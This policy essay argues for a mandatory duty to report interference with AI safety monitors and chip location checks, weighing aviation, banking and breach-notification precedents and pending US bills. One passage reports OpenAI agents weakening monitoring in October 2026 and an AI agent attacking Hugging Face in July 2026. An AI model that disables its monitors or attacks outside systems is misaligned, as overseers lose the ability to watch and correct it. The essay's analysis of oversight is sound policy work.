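Opponents mostly object to broader mandates. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to new models, and expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, replied that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). On chips, the former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to protect the AI chip industry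 by keeping such mandates out of the annual defence bill. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines in the Chip Security Act.

Reporting that someone has disabled a monitor a firm already runs costs much less than licensing a model or tracking a chip, so a person could oppose mandatory licensing and chip tracking and still accept a duty to report.

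### Interference as an early warning

In 1992 Nick Leeson, a trader at Barings Bank in Singapore, had a colleague change the bank's software so that the daily reports to London omitted one account. He hid his losses in that account until February 1995, when they reached £827 million and the bank collapsed. If someone had reported the software change when it was made, London would have learned of it while the losses were still small.

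Examples like this are easy to find because people remember when a disaster follows a disabled alarm and don't count the times when none does. The OpenAI agents that weakened monitoring in October 2026 had misread routine coding instructions, and no harm seems to have followed. A report about them would mainly have revealed a weak control.

A gap in monitoring matters whatever caused it, because nobody can be sure what else happened while the monitor was off. Interference is better evidence that a firm could have missed a danger than that a danger exists. The possibility of a missed danger is enough to justify a report, provided that somebody then finds out what happened during the gap.

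### What firms know and what they volunteer

The claim that only the firm knows about interference is strongest for safety monitoring, which happens inside the developer's network. Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had attacked it in July 2026, but the public learned from OpenAI whose agent it was.

Outsiders discover more about chip smuggling. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Outsiders usually see the smuggling but may never learn how the smugglers defeated a location check. The exporter needs that information to protect its other chips.

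Firms volunteer some information, as OpenAI did when it published its October incidents, but they choose which incidents to disclose. CalMatters reported in December 2025 that only three of 13 companies in a Stanford group's study regularly reported incidents. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't cooperate. A reporting duty removes that disadvantage by requiring all companies to report.

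The evidence about cyberattacks is better. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that listed American companies disclosed with attacks that the companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. In the month of discovery, share prices fell by about 0.7% for the disclosed attacks and about 3.6% for the withheld ones. The paper concludes that managers tend to withhold the more serious attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment, so the difference probably overstates how much worse the withheld attacks were. Still, a regulator that relied on voluntary reports of interference should expect to receive the milder cases.

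### Whether the recipient can act

The weakest premise in the case for compulsory reporting is currently that the agencies receiving reports can act on them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Employees can report catastrophic risks to the attorney general, who has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect depends heavily on the agencies enforcing it and the resources they get.

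A federal recipient would have more power. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days. Renewal would require a fresh finding. But a report that someone disabled a monitor would rarely justify a finding of imminent catastrophic risk by itself. The power to demand logs, which Moran's bill includes, would be useful far more often. An agency also needs staff who can read the logs, and one blog post argues in its title that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

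Officials may fail to act even when they have enough power. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, write that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce restricted exports to Megaspeed only on 23 November 2026, weeks after the affair became a public scandal. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Even so, the case suggests more reports wouldn't help much if officials didn't act on them.

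Moran's bill contains a partial remedy. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Secretary of Commerce to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours about any report that presents an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days about any supplemental report. It sets no such deadline for a less urgent first report. Members of Congress can't inspect a data centre themselves, but they can publicly question the Secretary if no one else has inspected it.

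On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced a separate bill to create a board that would investigate major cyber incidents. The board could not regulate anyone, and its reviews would not assign liability (Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*). It could work out how an attacker had defeated a monitor and warn other firms. Companies might also speak to it more freely than to a regulator.

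### The incentive not to look

Suppose two developers each have 40 acts of interference in a year. One checks all of its agents' activity, finds all 40 and reports them. The other checks a random 5%, finds two and reports those. Both have obeyed the law, but the careful developer looks 20 times worse and has spent far more. If its reports also bring investigations and bad publicity, its managers will have a reason to check less.

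The usual reply is to combine the duty with minimum requirements for monitoring, as Arnold and Llerena recommend for risk assessments. The FRONTIER Act would give the new Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for large developers' safety frameworks. The subjects listed in Trahan's summary include risk assessment, the security of model weights, incident response and decisions about internal use. The summary doesn't mention monitoring a developer's own agents, so the regulations would have to add that. They could specify what share of agent activity a developer must monitor, how long it must keep the logs, and who may switch a monitor off.

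American banks must already both monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD Bank's monitoring left out 92% of its transactions by number, worth about $18.3 trillion, so the bank couldn't report suspicious payments among them. It pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Without a duty to monitor, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case. But the gap lasted six years even though the bank had regulators and auditors, so a minimum monitoring requirement works only if somebody measures compliance.

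### Use protection and its price

A firm that reports interference may be admitting that its controls were poor or that its own staff disabled them. Companies have no right to refuse to report on the ground of self-incrimination, so barring the use of a report against the firm that made it is a policy choice. Legislators offer this protection because they expect franker and faster reports.

Moran's broad clause would bar anyone from using a developer's report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, or from demanding the report before a trial. The same would apply to emails and drafts that the developer wrote solely to prepare the report. A second provision would stop federal, state and local governments from using the submitted information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it.

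The clause has exceptions. Agencies could use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. The Secretary could use it to punish a breach of the reporting duty itself, for instance if the report showed that the company had waited a month to file it. And the developer would remain liable for the underlying conduct if someone could prove it with information obtained independently of the report.

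Suppose a manager switches off a monitor to meet a deadline, and an unwatched agent then destroys a customer's files. The developer reports this and attaches its logs. The customer can't use the report in court, but it can still demand the logs, because they existed before the report. A state attorney general is in a worse position, because the logs are now "information submitted" and the attorney general would have to show that the state obtained them some other way.

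If compulsory reports carry immunity, it can be difficult for prosecutors to prove that their evidence did not come from one. In 1990 an American appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran–Contra affair because witnesses might have drawn on testimony he had given Congress under immunity. A developer that expected an investigation could file a very full report first, then argue that everything the state later found had come from it.

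The ban on using the information "to regulate" the developer is also a mistake, or at least badly worded. If a year of reports showed that one company's monitors kept failing in the same way, the obvious response would be a stricter rule for that company. But the government would have to justify the rule under the public safety exception, and the company could dispute that in court.

Moran's clause protects only the developer. Prosecutors could use the report against the manager who switched off the monitor, or against a junior engineer whom the manager blamed. The clause encourages the firm to be frank, but one of these employees may be writing the report and would have a reason to hold back.

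A narrower clause would keep most of the benefit. It could bar the report itself from court but let investigators collect the underlying logs as usual, even if the report told them where to look. The firm could lose its protection if senior managers had ordered the interference. Those managers would then have less reason to report, but they probably wouldn't turn themselves in under Moran's clause either, because it doesn't protect them.

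### Leaks and duplicate reports

A good report explains how somebody defeated a monitor, and an attacker could use that explanation to defeat the same monitor elsewhere. This risk remains even when a government holds the reports. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the data, but it couldn't rule out that they had seen it.

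To limit the sensitive information sent, an urgent notice needs to identify only the monitor affected and the length of the gap in monitoring. The description of how the interference was done can stay on the developer's own systems, where officials can go and read it. This would be slower for the officials, and a dishonest firm could edit its account before they arrived, so the firm should have to preserve a fixed copy. Moran's bill leaves the protection of sensitive reports to procedures that the Secretary would write within 180 days.

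Duplicate reports are a smaller problem. From January 2027 a developer may have to report the same incident to five offices in three states and the European Union. Sending the form to all five takes an afternoon, but lawyers must decide whether the incident meets several different definitions, so a common definition would save more effort than a common portal. Critics also warn that recipients could get more reports than they can handle. False alarms can cause this, and so can the law itself, as the history of bank reporting shows.

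### Confidential reporting in aviation

In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal incident reports. Operators complained, and there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to a presentation by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). The Danish parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001, and the new system started that August. Denmark described it in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Breaching the system's confidentiality is an offence, as SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains.

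Danish air traffic control received 15 reports in the year before parliament introduced compulsory reporting, confidentiality and immunity, and 980 in the year after, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed its incident investigations. Because the three changes came together, we can't tell which of them caused the increase. The earlier fall in reports is more informative because it followed a loss of confidentiality alone.

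The main American aviation reporting system is voluntary. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which receives them as a third party on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). A regulation bars the FAA from using the reports for enforcement (NASA, 2021). According to NASA, a pilot whose violation comes to light some other way can also avoid the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and does not fall under a section of the aviation statute that deals with competence, the pilot had no violation in the previous five years, and the report arrived within 10 days.

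In aviation, neither Denmark nor the United States protects deliberate wrongdoing, since Denmark's immunity excludes sabotage and the American waiver covers only inadvertent acts. Interference is deliberate by definition, so aviation is a weak precedent for protecting the person who did it. It is a much better one for protecting a technician who finds an unplugged device or who unplugged it by accident. Pilots also have a motive to report that a cloud provider lacks, because they may be on board when the same fault recurs.

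Even a good reporting system misses a lot of safety information. In a survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, where the law protects honest reporting, 33% said they had failed to report or under-reported safety information to their airline. The figure in an earlier survey of Australian pilots was 53%. European law may explain some of the difference, but the two groups could differ in other ways.

### Suspicious activity reports from banks

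American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction involves crime, usually within 30 days of detecting it. The law shields them from lawsuits by the customers they report and forbids them to tip those customers off. A bank can face a large fine for failing to report, but none for reporting an innocent customer in good faith. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows how this leads to defensive reporting, in which banks report more and more doubtful cases as the fine for not reporting rises. Eventually investigators can no longer pick out the important cases, so higher fines can leave the government knowing less.

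Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the institutions that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The banks had an interest in a low figure, and it leaves out cases where investigators found what they needed in the database without contacting the bank. Still, much of the effort probably went into reports that nobody used.

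Much like a bank, a compute provider would have little to lose by reporting a customer and could be fined for not doing so. But if ten frontier developers each sent 100 reports a week, the recipient would get only 52,000 a year, about 1% of the number financial institutions send. A factual trigger, such as a monitor that has stopped sending data, would also leave less room for defensive reporting than a requirement to report anything "suspicious". If the regulator still received too many reports, it could charge a small fee per report or lower the fines, based on Takáts' model.

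### Breach notification laws

American states adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times from 2003 onwards, which let researchers compare states with and without them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. They measured identity theft using consumers' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. The laws could have increased complaints by making people more aware of identity theft, in which case the true reduction was larger than estimated.

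The result is encouraging but doesn't apply well to AI. A breach notice goes to the victims, who can freeze their credit or change a password the same day. Interference usually has no identifiable victim, and the report goes to an official who may do nothing. Breach laws also work partly through embarrassment, since a company that has to write to a million customers has a reason to improve its security beforehand. Companies that report confidentially to a state agency would face much less of that pressure. Publishing yearly figures for each developer would restore some of it, but would also hurt the reputations of the firms that search hardest for interference, because they would find more.

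### Whether the benefits exceed the costs

A rough calculation shows what the last premise depends on. A duty is worth having if

q × a × L > c

where c is the average cost of a report to the firm and the government together, q is the chance that the report reveals a serious danger nobody else would have reported, a is the chance that the recipient then prevents the harm, and L is the size of that harm.

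Suppose, for illustration, that each report costs $50,000, one report in 1,000 reveals such a danger, and the recipient then prevents the harm one time in ten. The duty breaks even if the harm would have cost $500 million, half the amount of damage that counts as catastrophic under SB 53. If the recipient succeeds only one time in 100, the harm would have to cost $5 billion. Making the recipient ten times as likely to prevent the harm is worth as much as making reports ten times as likely to reveal a danger, and it is probably easier.

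Nobody knows the real values, but the costs of a narrow duty are bounded, since few firms would have to report and most of them already run the monitors, while the harms might be enormous. That favours a compulsory duty with a factual trigger and a short first notice. It doesn't favour requiring a long report of every suspicious act by every agent, because q would fall and c would rise. The case is also weaker if reports go only to an office that can't investigate. Some objections to compute monitoring, such as customers' privacy, concern data collection and would remain even if reporting cost nothing.

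### How anyone finds out about silence

In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. State laws required Uber to notify many of them, but its security chief arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign confidentiality agreements. The public found out a year later, after a new chief executive had taken over. A court convicted the security chief in 2022, but the secret might have lasted much longer if the old management had stayed.

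Audits are the most systematic check. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an independent audit every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier, who could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The developer would choose and presumably pay the verifier, an arrangement that compromised some financial auditors. To guard against this, the bill would have the Government Accountability Office check each year whether verifiers are still independent of the industry.

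What an auditor finds also depends on how they search. Suppose a developer has hidden three incidents that happened on different days of the year. An auditor who reads the complete logs for 30 random days has about a 23% chance of finding at least one. An auditor who goes through the full alarm register and checks what happened after each serious alarm will find all three, provided they set off alarms and nobody has deleted the entries. Auditors should therefore start with the alarm register and check that the developer can't edit it.

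Employees can reveal what an audit misses. SB 53 protects any employee who tells the authorities that a developer broke the law, including by failing to report a critical safety incident, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it. If an employer retaliates, the employee can sue, and the burden of proof shifts to the employer. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and update their boards quarterly on the reports it receives.

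LawAI identifies several gaps:

- Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can safely report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken the law. It is unclear how many people that includes.
- The law leaves out contractors, who often do safety testing.
- The danger must meet the law's threshold for catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
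- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue.

These gaps are serious for interference with oversight. An engineer who sees a manager switch off the logging on a training run hasn't seen a critical safety incident, so the company has no incident to report. She could show a violation if the company's published safety framework promised continuous logging, because large developers must follow their frameworks. Otherwise she would need to be a covered employee and have reasonable cause to believe the missing logs put more than 50 lives at risk.

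Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help her. It would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). They write that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to promise never to disparage the company, which backed down after press coverage. Grassley's bill would also cover contractors and former employees. He tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

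The FRONTIER Act's July text would let members of the public report incidents in confidence, but it has no protection against retaliation, so an employee could be fired for reporting. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this omission odd because the same sponsors' earlier draft covered the whole industry.

Congress has considered paying people to report chip smuggling. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act passed the Senate without objection on 20 May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*. It would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected because of their information. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days, which would also put pressure on BIS if it were slow to act. For the hypothetical shipment of 1,000 chips at $30,000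 each, the reward could be $6 million to $18 million if the maximum penalty of $60 million were collected.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the proposal as well (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*). The version introduced in the House pays only when the collected fine exceeds $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* doesn't list the proposal among the three chip bills cleared for the defence package. It will lapse unless Congress passes it some other way by 3 January 2027.

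A whistleblower's reward depends on the fine being paid, so someone who reports a shell company in Malaysia gets nothing if the company goes bankrupt first. The reward also depends on there being a violation. If exporters had no duty to report tampering, an employee who revealed that her company had ignored it might expose no offence and earn no reward. If the Commerce Department added that duty to its chip security rule, failing to report tampering would violate export law, and she could be paid for revealing it.
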